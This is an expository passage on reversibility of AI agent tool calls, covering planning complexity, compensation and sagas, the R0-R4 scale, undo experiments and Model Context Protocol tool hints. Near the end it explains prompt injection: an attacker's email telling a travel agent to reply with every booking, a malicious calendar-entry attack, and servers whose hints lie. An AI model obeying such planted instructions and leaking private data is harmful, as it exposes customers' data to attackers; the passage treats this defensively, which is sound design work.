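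Whether an action is reversible depends on what the developer includes in the state. If the state includes the customer's balance, `book(14C)` is formally irreversible, because cancelling the flight loses 60 that no sequence of the agent's tools can restore. If the state leaves out the balance and the cancelled seat goes back on sale, the agent can cancel and hold the seat again, so booking is reversible at a cost of 60. Both descriptions are accurate, but the agent would be equally careful under each only if its budget were below 60.

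### How hard reversibility is to decide

Deciding whether an action is reversible is as hard as planning. Med, Morak and colleagues (2025) show this for strong reversibility in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, adapting a construction from the 2020 paper. The construction takes any planning problem and adds a blank state outside it, a start action that leads from the blank state to the problem's initial state, and an end action that leads from any goal state back to the blank state. The only way to reverse the start action is to reach a goal state and then take the end action, so deciding whether the start action is reversible also decides whether the planning problem has a solution.

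The table gives the worst-case difficulty of several versions of the question. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved using memory polynomial in the size of the description, and EXPTIME contains those that can be solved in exponential time. NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE are larger classes. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

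| What has to exist | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| For a deterministic action, an undo sequence for each state | PSPACE-complete |
| For a deterministic action, one sequence for all possible states | PSPACE-complete |
| For a nondeterministic action, a policy that may restore the state | PSPACE-complete |
| For a nondeterministic action, a policy for each state that is sure to restore it | EXPTIME-complete |
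| For a nondeterministic action, one policy that is sure to restore every state | EXPTIME-hard, and in NEXPTIME |
| For an action with parameters and a fixed set of objects, an undo sequence for each call and state | EXPSPACE-complete |
| The same for any set of objects, in states that meet an arbitrary logical condition | Undecidable |

Strong reversibility is harder to classify when one policy must work for all states, for the same reason that the notification example fails. As Med and colleagues explain, the policy selects each action from the current state alone. If two recoveries pass through the same state but lead to different destinations, the policy can't direct both correctly. Recoveries for different states must therefore not interfere with one another, and exactly how hard it is to find such a set of recoveries remains open.

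*On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, covers the reversibility of actions with parameters. Its results are relevant to tool definitions, because a definition such as `hold_seat(x)` stands for as many actions as there are seats. Under one of its theorems, if different parameters always take different values, an action with parameters has a single reverse plan for all states exactly when one sample call does. For example, a developer who proves that `hold_seat(14C)` has such a plan has proved it for every seat on every flight.

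These are worst cases, and many practical questions are much easier. Chrpa and colleagues show that a reverse plan that works for all states can use only the variables in the action's own precondition, provided every variable has at least two possible values. A program looking for a way to undo a seat hold can therefore ignore the customers, the payments and all the other seats. The same simplification can prove that an action is irreversible. Ignoring the other variables removes any obstacles they might present, so if there is still no way to undo the action, there is none in the full problem.

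Med and colleagues tested methods of this kind on 20 standard planning domains with nondeterministic actions. Averaged over the domains, the researchers proved 35% of actions weakly reversible in all states by one policy and 33% irreversible in all states, and left 32% undecided. They also found strong policies for nearly all the weakly reversible actions. The programs took between 0.05 and 0.19 seconds on average, depending on the test. The methods classified every action in seven of the domains but fewer than 3% in one about stacking blocks, where most actions change variables that their preconditions don't mention.

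A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the action descriptions it uses. If a deletion also erases the backups but its description omits this effect, a planner may prove that restoring a backup reverses the deletion.

### Learning reversibility without a model

Reinforcement learning researchers have estimated reversibility from experience instead of from a written model. Relative reachability, the side-effect penalty, also depends on which states an agent can get back to. These methods predate today's tool-calling agents, and researchers tested them mainly in simulated control tasks and games.

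*Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) aimed to let robots practise a task without a person resetting the environment after each attempt. It trained two policies together: a forward policy that learned the task, and a reset policy that learned to return the environment to its starting condition. The reset policy's value function estimated how well a reset would go from a given state. When the forward policy proposed an action with too low an estimate, the program aborted the attempt and let the reset policy take over. In experiments, this greatly reduced the number of manual resets and also reduced the number of actions that led to irreversible states.

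Daum and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic world, an agent can return to the start from every reachable state if and only if it can undo every action. A reset leads to the starting state, not to the state just before the action, but from there the agent can repeat the steps that led to the state it wants. An agent that has spent three hours on a task may therefore have to repeat hours of work to undo one action.

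The value function also reflects what the reset policy has learned so far. A low estimate may mean that no way back exists, or only that the policy hasn't found one yet. A high estimate for an unfamiliar action is a guess, which the program can improve by trying the action. That is acceptable in a simulation but not with a customer's only copy of a file.

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) did without the reset policy. They trained a classifier on pairs of observations from the same run to predict which came first. An intact vase always comes before a broken one, so the classifier learns to order that pair confidently. If a door can appear open first or closed first, the classifier can't do better than chance. The researchers treated confident predictions as a sign of an irreversible action, and used them to discourage such actions during exploration or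 to reject them outright. They tested the approach on tasks including Sokoban, a puzzle in which one bad push of a box can make the level unsolvable. In simpler artificial tasks, the approach produced control policies that never failed.

Training needs no labels, because every log contains the order of events. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) present *POLAR*, a system that searches for an inverse before a tool call runs. They credit both methods with helping to establish reversibility as a matter of degree.

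#### When the usual order is misleading

The order of events in a log shows what agents did, which may differ from what they could have done. Suppose the travel agency has logs of 1,000 sessions. In each one, the agent holds a free seat, and in 30 of them it later releases the seat. "Free" comes before "held" 1,000 times, and "held" comes before "free" 30 times. A classifier trained on these pairs would learn that "free" comes first with a probability of

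1,000 / 1,030 ≈ 97%

and would treat holding a seat as nearly irreversible. Yet `release_seat` works every time. Agents seldom use it because customers who ask for a seat usually want to keep it. With a different mix of customers, the estimate would change although the tools were exactly the same.

Classifying an irreversible action as reversible is more dangerous than the opposite mistake. Suppose an agent deletes a file called `report.csv` every morning, and another program writes a new file with that name every night. In the logs, the file's presence comes before its absence roughly as often as after it, so the deletion looks reversible. But if an employee had added notes to yesterday's file, the new file doesn't contain them. A classifier given only file names would treat the two files as the same state. One given the contents could tell them apart, but would need far more data, since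 most contents appear only once.

Counting reversals in such logs is a poor way to judge reversibility. One session is enough to show that reversal is possible in at least one state, if the agent released a seat and a check confirmed that everything was as before. We can't tell whether reversal was possible in the 970 sessions without a release, because nobody tried it.

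## Compensation and classes of reversibility

Cancelling the ticket for seat 14C returns 340 of the 400 the customer paid, and most customers would accept the loss of 60. Database researchers call an action like `cancel` a compensating action and have studied how to use such actions since the 1980s.

### Sagas

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses database transactions that run for hours or days. A database normally guarantees that a transaction either completes in full or has no effect, and to do this it locks the records the transaction uses until the transaction ends. If one transaction reserves seats on five flights and pauses for the customer's input after each, everyone else who wants a seat on those flights has to wait.

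A saga splits the long transaction into steps *T*₁, …, *T*ₙ. Each step completes by itself and releases its locks, and the programmer supplies a compensating step *C*ᵢ for every step except the last. The system then guarantees that it will run one of two sequences, either

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

or, for some *j* < *n*,

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Suppose a customer wants an outbound flight, a return flight and a hotel room, and the agent books them in that order. Each flight costs 400 and has a cancellation fee of 60. If the hotel turns out to be full, the agent cancels the return flight and then the outbound one. The saga ensures that the customer isn't left with flights and no room, but the customer has lost 120 in fees. If the agent had tried the hotel first, the customer would have paid no fees.

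A compensating step often can't just restore the old data. Suppose a flight had 60 reservations before the agent booked a seat, and other agencies have sold two more since. Resetting the count to 60 would erase those two sales. Garcia-Molina and Salem instead have the compensating step subtract one from the current number, which gives 62. They also note that a second letter can explain a mistake in the first, and a message to the bank can stop a cheque, but it may be impossible to undo the firing of a missile.

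The compensating step can also fail. If its code has a bug, running it again will probably produce the same error, leaving the system unable to finish or abandon the saga. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest providing an alternative version of the code or having a programmer repair the step by hand, which they call inelegant but practical. Some sagas can avoid compensation by retrying each failed step until it succeeds. This works for calculating interest on bank accounts, but probably not for booking a room in a full hotel.

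Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends making compensating steps idempotent, so that a program can repeat them after a failure. For example, if the reply to `cancel` is lost, a second call must not pay another 340.

#### What compensation leaves behind

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, asked when compensation removes every trace of an action. Let *X* be a history containing the action, its compensation and the other transactions that depended on the action's results. Let *Y* be a history containing only those other transactions. Starting from state *S*, the compensation is sound if

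*X*(*S*) = *Y*(*S*)

In their example, a flight has 100 seats and 95 reservations, and the airline has so far rejected ten requests. One customer reserves five seats. Another asks for three, which the airline rejects because the flight is full. The first customer then cancels.

| | Seats reserved | Requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| With the reservation and its cancellation | 95 | 11 |
| Without either | 98 | 10 |

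Korth and colleagues call the outcome "intuitively acceptable" even though the compensation isn't sound, but the customer who couldn't get three seats might not find it acceptable. Even `hold_seat`, which `release_seat` reverses exactly, can affect other customers, because one may see that 14C is taken and buy a ticket elsewhere. The formal definition of reversibility doesn't account for anyone who acts between the call and its reversal.

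Korth and colleagues prove that compensation is sound if each of its operations commutes with each operation of the dependent transactions, meaning that their order makes no difference. For example, adding money to an account commutes with subtracting money from it, but cancelling five seats does not commute with a request that succeeds only if three seats are free.

What counts as an acceptable result is partly a business decision. Korth and colleagues mention a shop that takes back goods. The shop may give a refund or store credit, it may or may not cancel the replacement it ordered from its supplier, and it may keep the customer on its mailing list. A developer can't work out these choices from the definition of the purchase tool.

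#### Compensation in agent systems

According to *AtomicFaaS* (2026), systems that apply sagas to agents get the compensating call from either a developer or a model. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) notes that SagaLLM, which uses a model, relies on prompts both to find the compensating tool and to fill in its arguments. This is risky because a model that invents a booking number, for example, can do further damage during compensation.

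Compensation also needs its own permissions, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. An agent with permission to book may not have permission to cancel. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a policy which authorises an action should also implicitly authorise its compensation. This would prevent an agent from being left with a half-finished task that it isn't allowed to undo, but compensation can be more dangerous than the action it repairs. Creating a database table is harmless, but deleting it destroys any data other people have since added. A safer policy would let the agent delete a table only if the agent created it and nobody else has used it.

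*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found any kind of rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### Two classifications for agents

Knowing before a call whether anyone could reverse or compensate for it helps in deciding what an agent may do without asking. In April 2026, Zhai and colleagues proposed four classes of reversibility.

| Class | Definition | Examples from the paper |
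|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action leaves the world unchanged | Read a file; query a database |
| Reversible | An inverse action restores the earlier state exactly | Create a file, then delete it |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but another action leads to a state that is acceptable under the new request | Book a ticket, then cancel it for a fee; send an email, then a correction |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Settle a payment; delete unique data without a backup |

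Under the definition of the third class, an action's class can depend on what the user asks for next. Suppose our customer, who started with 1,000, books the flight for 400 and then decides to travel a day later. Cancelling leaves the customer with 940. If the later flight costs 900, cancelling is adequate compensation. If it costs 950, cancelling is inadequate, because the customer can no longer afford a flight they could have bought before the agent booked anything.

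Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio ρ, the share of a task's tools that belong to the first two classes. Of the agency's five tools, `hold_seat` and `release_seat` are reversible, while `book`, `cancel` and `email_customer` are at best compensable, so ρ is 0.4. They conclude that a run of *n* actions will contain on average at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions that are hard to undo. This doesn't follow unless the agent calls its tools about equally often. If an agent makes 18 holds and releases, then books one seat and sends one email, only two of its 20 calls are hard to undo, while the formula predicts at least 12.

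#### The R0 to R4 scale

In November 2026 Waghmare and Sufi published a scale of five classes, each with a suggested policy for the agent. The examples in the last column are from our travel agency.

| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Look up a booking |
| R1: restorable | The earlier state is on record, the principal can write it back, and nobody outside the principal's control has observed the change | Act, then notify | Edit a private draft after saving a copy |
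| R2: compensable | A known action reaches an accepted equivalent state at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or spend from a budget approved in advance | Book a ticket that has a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3: hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort; changes to access, credentials, availability or physical things also belong here | Ask every time | Withdraw a colleague's access to the booking system |
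| R4: irreversible | The action discloses something, destroys something unrecoverable, or has another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act without explicit authorisation | Email a customer |

The principal is the party whose existing authority the label assumes, so the same call can have different labels for an employee and an administrator. A call's most serious effect determines its class, and any call the classifier doesn't recognise gets R4.

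For exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements:

- Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
- The principal must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
- No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log can meet the first requirement but not the other two. If it records that an employee's salary was 50,000 before an agent changed it, the agent can't restore the figure without write access to the payroll, and restoring it doesn't reverse the payment if the bank has already paid the wrong amount. The third requirement also excludes `hold_seat` from R1 if other customers can see the seat map. This is stricter than the formal definition, under which the hold is fully reversible.

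R3 covers cases that the four-class scheme handles awkwardly. For example, Crane couldn't restore the PocketOS database himself, but Railway's staff could. The four-class scheme would need to label the deletion compensable or irreversible, and neither label would tell Crane to telephone Railway. However, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge, R3 mixes recoveries that need a person with whole categories of action, such as access changes, that may be easy to reverse. (POLAR, from Kang and colleagues, instead gives each compensation a weight for what it fails to recover.)

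### Testing whether undo works

A label such as R1 is a claim that a particular recovery procedure works. Waghmare and Sufi tested several such claims on files, databases and web browsers. The tests were small, used invented data and covered procedures chosen because they seemed likely to have exceptions, so they can disprove a claim that an undo always works but can't show how often undo fails in practice.

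#### Files

The first experiment compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file, using a copy that a program had saved before the edit. The first method restored the whole saved copy. The second restored it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removes the agent's changes where they don't overlap with anyone else's.

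| After the agent's edit | Write back the whole copy | Write back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

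All four test files gave the same results, though they differed only in their characters and line endings. Writing back the whole copy always restored the original bytes, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that checked only for those bytes. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery test should measure both whether the agent's change is gone and whether later legitimate work survives.

#### Git and SQLite

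Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, stores each version as a commit. The registry that accompanies the scale gave committing a draft label of R1, on the grounds that the soft reset command undoes it. The reset worked for ordinary commits, but when a commit completed a merge of two lines of work, it restored the files without the markers that record that a merge is in progress. Committing again would then create a version with no recorded link to the work it merged.

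Undoing failed in a different way when a colleague had made a commit after the agent's. The command to go back one version removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on the disk. A program that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest avoided this because it made no change when the check failed.

The tests also included SQLite, a small database program. Deleting a newly created table restored the earlier state, unless the table numbered its rows automatically, in which case an empty internal table remained. That leftover is harmless, but it makes the action R2 rather than R1. More seriously, as described earlier, deleting the table also deleted a row that someone else had added to it.

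Changes to existing rows were easier to handle. SQLite's `ROLLBACK` command couldn't undo them, because the tool committed each change before replying. But the test program had saved the old value, so it could issue a conditional update that restored that value only if the row still contained what the agent had written. This worked when someone had since changed a different row. When someone had changed the same row, the update matched no rows and left the newer value in place.

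#### Closed browser tabs

Agents that operate a browser sometimes close a tab in which someone was writing. Researchers closed tabs containing unsent drafts and then used each browser's command for reopening a closed tab.

| How the page handled the draft | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Full text | Nothing |
| Plain text box, saved in temporary session storage | Full text | Nothing |
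| Plain text box, saved in the browser after every edit | Full text | Full text |
| Plain text box, only the first edit saved | Full text | First edit only |
| Rich text editor, nothing saved | Nothing | Nothing |

Opening the page's address afresh worked less well, restoring the full text in all three browsers only if the page had saved every edit. The difference between the browsers in the table may come from the test method, because the researchers operated Safari through its normal desktop interface and the other two by automation. Still, an agent can't tell from the name of a "close tab" tool whether calling it will lose someone's work.

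### What a class depends on

The same tool can belong to any of the five classes. The table shows how Waghmare and Sufi's criteria apply when an agent deletes an internal sales report that nobody outside the company has seen.

| Circumstances | Class |
|---|---|
| An argument asks only for a preview of what the call would delete | R0 |
| The agent has saved a copy and can write it back | R1 |
| No copy exists, but the agent can order an equivalent report for 5 | R2 |
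| Only an administrator can restore the backup | R3 |
| The only backup expired last night | R4 |

Waghmare and Sufi use rules to account for a tool call's arguments. They first assign each tool the class of its most serious use. A rule can then lower the class for a narrowly defined form of the call, such as one that requests a preview. The rule must identify something that makes the call safe, because the absence of an obviously dangerous word is weak evidence of safety.

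A deployment can also lower a call's class to R1 by saving the earlier state. It must declare what it saves, how to restore it and how long it keeps the copy, and confirm that the copy exists before the call runs. If saving fails, the original class applies. In the file experiment, the program withheld the edit whenever it couldn't make a copy. A saved file doesn't justify a lower class for anything else the call does, such as making a payment or triggering an automation.

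A reversibility label assigned before the call can't account for changes that other people make later. The label therefore needs a condition, such as "restorable while nobody else has edited the file", and the program that performs the undo has to check it. A recoverable action can still cause harm. For example, customers can't use a database during an hour-long outage, even if the data is all restored afterwards.

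### Disclosure

Researchers disagree about whether an agent can compensate for sending an email. Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for supervising agents that operate ordinary applications, also classifies it as compensable. *AtomicFaaS* gives a sent email as an example of an effect that nothing can compensate for. Waghmare and Sufi put intended delivery to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message.

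The disagreement is partly about which effect of the email matters. If an agent tells a customer the wrong departure time, a correction repairs the damage as long as the customer reads it before leaving for the airport. But a second message cannot make the customer forget someone else's passport number once the agent has sent it. An effect by which someone learns something is called a disclosure. `email_customer` can cause either problem, depending on the text of the email.

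*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences as well as by the command. For example, reverting a file on a programmer's computer does not retract a release that contained it. Similarly, if an agent makes a document public for ten minutes, making it private again restores the access setting exactly, but anyone who downloaded the document still has a copy.

Some disclosures do less lasting damage than others. If an agent reveals a password, changing it makes the disclosed one useless, provided nobody has used it yet, but a customer's date of birth can't be changed. Waghmare and Sufi's rules don't allow a deployment to lower the class of either disclosure, which is a reasonable default because the agent rarely knows whether anyone has already used a leaked password. A description should still record that changing the password is the right response.

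It can also be hard to decide whether a disclosure is part of an action. Waghmare and Sufi distinguish content that the agent means to deliver from notifications that accompany another change, and classify a notification by whether the agent can undo that change. Booking seat 14C sends the airline the customer's name and date of birth. Every flight booking is R4 if this counts as intended delivery, but a booking with a fixed fee is R2 if it is incidental. The agency would need to ask for explicit authorisation every time under the first reading, but could let the agent spend from a budget under the second. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

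### Undo windows

Many services allow an undo only for a limited time. An action's description should give the length of this window, the event that starts it and who can undo the action.

An undo window is useful only if someone notices the mistake before it closes. Suppose an agency checks its agent's deletions once a week, and mistakes are equally likely at any time. A 48-hour window will still be open for only the mistakes from the last two days, so the agency can undo

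2 / 7 ≈ 29%

of them. The same window would cover every mistake if the agency checked daily and acted promptly.

The window for undoing an action may end with an event instead of at a set time. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for agents that work on shared data, each tool has one part that saves what an undo would need, one that performs the action, and one that reverses it. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves the database's structure and contents. The system deletes this saved material when the agent's session commits, after which no undo is possible. A developer using such a system has to make sure that any review happens before the commit.

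The default outcome when nobody acts matters as much as the length of the window. A deletion at Railway becomes final after 48 hours unless someone cancels it, while a seat hold expires after 24 hours unless the agent books the seat. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that outside services should offer agents more actions like the seat hold, which take effect only when confirmed. If an agent crashes halfway through a task, its unconfirmed changes could then expire. The paper leaves open how long services should keep these changes. Too short a limit would cancel legitimate work that takes hours.

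A button marked "undo" may cancel a message before it is sent or retract it after delivery. If an email service waits 30 seconds before sending, cancelling during that time prevents the disclosure completely. Retracting a message after delivery only removes it from the inbox, and the recipient may already have read it.

### Do people agree on the classes?

Waghmare and Sufi's registry contains draft labels for 536 tools. They also compared these labels with the tools' own hints. To review the labels, they selected 150 tools, including every tool labeled R1 or R2. Sufi rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower.

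| Registry label | Tools rated | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The match rate of 50.7% does not measure the registry's accuracy, because nobody knows the correct labels. It also doesn't measure agreement between independent judges, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and made 139 of the ratings by approving batches of suggestions from an AI system that had also helped draft the registry. Some of the suggestions were wrong. For example, the AI system rated a browser search tool R0 because it missed an option to write the results to a file.

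The figure also depends heavily on which tools are in the sample. Tools labeled R0 make up 62% of the registry but only 23% of the sample. If we weight the same ratings by each class's share of the registry, the match rate rises to about 74%.

The R1 row is the most informative because R1 is the only class in which the suggested policy lets an agent change something without asking first, and the review moved 30 of the 31 tools in R1 to a class that requires asking. Some of these differences come from assumptions about who might observe a change or who could restore it, so a developer could settle them by specifying those conditions for a particular deployment. Until a developer does so, "restorable" is the label that most needs to be checked by testing the actual undo procedure.

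## Action ontologies and tool annotations

Waghmare and Sufi's registry describes each of its 536 tools separately, so anyone who adds another has to write its record from scratch. An action ontology can reduce that work. It is a formal vocabulary of action types, the things they affect and the relations between them, and it lets a program derive facts about a new tool from facts already stated about its type.

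For the travel agency, an ontology could start with these statements.

| Statement | What a program can derive |
|---|---|
| Every message discloses its content to the recipient, and `email_customer` is a message | Emailing is a disclosure, and so is a new `text_customer` tool once a developer declares it to be a message |
| Every purchase requires the customer's approval, and `book` is a purchase | `book` requires approval, even if nobody wrote that in its own record |
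| `release_seat` is the inverse of `hold_seat` | Which call undoes a hold |
| `cancel` compensates for `book` | Which call to make if the trip falls through, and that it won't restore the earlier state exactly |
| `hold_seat` produces a hold, and `book` consumes one | The hold has to come first, and one hold can't support two bookings |

The first two rows use inheritance, in which a type passes its properties to everything that belongs to it. The other rows relate tools to one another. A list of fields for a single tool records such a relation only if someone mentions the other tool in it.

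Inheritance also spreads mistakes. Suppose a developer states that an administrator can restore any deleted item from a backup. A tool that deletes a volume together with its backups would wrongly inherit that property. OWL, the standard language for web ontologies, follows ordinary logic, so a subtype can't cancel a property it inherits. The developer would have to notice the exception and then split deletions into two types.

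Relations also need conditions. `release_seat(14C)` reverses `hold_seat(14C)` only while the hold lasts, and `cancel` needs the booking number that `book` returned. A usable "inverse of" relation therefore has to specify when it applies and where the second call gets its arguments. (POLAR uses an ontology to find candidates for an inverse.)

### OWL-S

OWL-S, which a group of researchers submitted to the World Wide Web Consortium in November 2004, applied OWL to web services. An OWL-S description has a profile that helps programs find the service, a model of the process the service carries out, and a grounding that links the model to the messages exchanged with the service.

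The OWL-S process model covers inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. Inputs and outputs are information, such as a card number and a confirmation, while preconditions and effects concern the world, such as the card being valid and being charged. Effects can be conditional, so a bookseller can describe one result for a book in stock and another for a book that has sold out. OWL-S therefore had fields for much of what tool definitions still omit, but none for reversibility.

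Few companies published such descriptions, probably more because of incentives than logic. The company that ran a service had to write its description, but the benefit went to people whose programs could choose and combine services automatically, and hardly anyone had such a program. Two airlines also had to agree on what "seat" and "fare" meant, or someone had to translate between their vocabularies. A service worked equally well whether its description was right or wrong, so errors could easily go unnoticed.

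### Compiling an ontology into tools

*Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) addresses the last of these problems by making the ontology part of the running program. The agent reads chemistry papers about metal–organic polyhedra (cage-like molecules) and records how chemists made them. The ontology defines things such as synthesis steps, chemicals and temperatures, and how they may be connected.

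GPT-5 reads the ontology and writes Python functions for creating and linking records, and another agent turns these functions into MCP tools. The agent that reads the papers can create or change records only through these tools. The ontology's formal rules become checks that run on every call, covering which kinds of things a relation may connect, what type of data a field holds and how many values it may have. Its English comments, which may describe what to exclude or how to name things, become guidance for the agent.

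In one example, a paper reports heating a mixture "at 120 C". The agent calls the temperature tool with the unit "C", and the tool rejects the call because the ontology allows only "degree Celsius" and "kelvin". The error message lists both allowed units, and the agent's second call succeeds.

Zhou and colleagues compared the agent's records for 30 papers against 6,705 hand-annotated items. Precision is the share of the agent's items that were correct, recall is the share of the annotated items that it found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The last column comes from a run with the checks and their error messages switched off.

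| Kind of information | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis steps | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.843 | 0.572 |
| Chemicals | 1.000 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| Measurements of the product | 0.868 | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Building units of the molecule | 0.762 | 0.780 | 0.771 | 0.768 |
| All items | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 | Not reported |

The checks greatly improved synthesis steps, about three quarters of the items, but barely affected the rest. Without them, the agent left out, misnumbered or unnecessarily split steps. The run without the checks also removed the messages, so its results can't separate the benefit of refusing bad calls from that of explaining the refusals.

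A record can satisfy every rule and still be false. For example, if the agent misreads 120 degrees as 210, the tool accepts the wrong value. Even with the checks on, about 17% of the step details the agent recorded did not match the annotations.

Writing the tools and prompts cost $5.70 in model fees, and processing a paper cost $3.35 on average, so the labour of formal description is no longer the obstacle it was in 2004. However, someone still had to write the ontology, and Zhou and colleagues tried only one ontology in one field and did not test what happens when it changes.

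Their tools also write to the project's own database, where a wrong entry is easy to remove. The ontology describes chemistry and doesn't cover what a call does to the outside world. A similar system for the travel agency could make `book` reject a price without a currency or a ticket without a passenger, but someone would still have to specify that `cancel` returns 340 of the 400.

### The four hints in the Model Context Protocol

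Most tool developers publish much less than an ontology. Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has let a server, the program that offers the tools, attach four optional hints to each tool. The client, the application that runs the agent, can use these hints to decide how to treat a call. The protocol's schema defines the hints, and a March 2026 post by the protocol's maintainers suggests uses for them.

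| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates (when false, it only adds) | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False | Retry after a failure |
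| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does | True | Examine the output for untrusted content |

The second and third hints apply only if the tool is not read-only. The defaults describe the worst case, so a client should treat a tool without hints as one that may destroy things, can't be repeated safely and reaches the outside world.

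`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` can both be true, as they are for an account-deletion tool in Nuxt's toolkit for building MCP servers.

A tool's `destructiveHint` doesn't indicate whether its effects can be reversed. The hint should be false for `email_customer`, which only adds a message, even though nobody can take the message back. A tool that changes a customer's language from English to French overwrites a value, so its hint should be true, but the agent can immediately change the language back. A client that warns its user only about destructive tools would warn about the language change and send the email without a warning.

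`book` is hard to classify because it creates a booking, which many developers would consider an addition, but also uses up the hold and spends 400 of the customer's money.

According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, "outside" could mean anything beyond the company's network or anything beyond the user's own machine, depending on where the server runs.

#### Trusting a hint

When developers first discussed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of information it can't trust. Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint and leaves each client to decide which servers to trust.

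The maintainers' post acknowledges that a server can set `readOnlyHint` to true and delete the user's files anyway. Hints also can't enforce anything, so a company that needs to guarantee that a tool won't send data out should restrict network access or run the tool in a sandbox. The post distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one, and recommends putting contracts in the authorisation system or the software that runs the tool.

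False hints can cause harm mainly when they relax a check, since one that tightens a check only annoys the user. A client could therefore reasonably let any server's hints tighten its checks, but let only trusted servers' hints relax them.

Clients mostly use hints from trusted servers to decide when to ask for confirmation. A policy program can also combine the hints with other information, for example to block open-world tools once a session has read private data. However, many servers provide no hints, clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults, and most clients trust a server simply because the user installed it. The maintainers knew of no client that displays the hints when it asks for approval.

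They attribute part of this to a split among users. Developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more annotations than the protocol offers.

#### Tools in combination

Hints describe one tool at a time, so even a complete and accurate set can miss risks that come from combining tools. The maintainers cite what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A language model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in content it reads, so an agent with all three might send private data to the attacker. Researchers demonstrated such an attack using a malicious calendar entry, a server for reading calendars, and a tool for running code.

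Suppose the travel agency's agent can search bookings, read incoming mail and email customers. An attacker posing as a customer sends a message telling the agent to reply with every booking for next week. Searching and reading are harmless by themselves, and a client may approve both automatically because they are read-only. When the agent asks to send the reply, the email tool has the same hints as it would for an ordinary booking confirmation, even though the session now contains private data and an attacker's text.

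### Proposals for richer annotations

The current revision of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists no change to the four hints, but two of the changes it lists affect matters the hints describe. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, must now give the client an identifier, which the agent passes as an ordinary argument, so the call shows that it depends on an earlier one. If a connection breaks while a server is replying, the client must resend the request as a new one. The list includes no exception for tools that aren't idempotent, so a `book` call that went through before the connection broke could run twice unless the server recognises the repeat.

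Contributors have proposed several improvements to the annotations in Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). *SEP-1862*, by Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), is the most relevant to the problem of arguments. It starts with the example of a tool, `manage_files`, that can read, write or delete. Because hints apply to the whole tool, its developer has to mark it destructive, and the client then asks for confirmation even when the agent is only reading.

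The proposal adds a request called `tools/resolve`. Before calling a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and intended arguments, and the server returns the tool's definition with hints for those arguments. For `manage_files` with the action "read", `readOnlyHint` becomes true and `destructiveHint` becomes false. The original hints still describe the worst case, and a client that wasn't going to ask the user for approval can skip the request.

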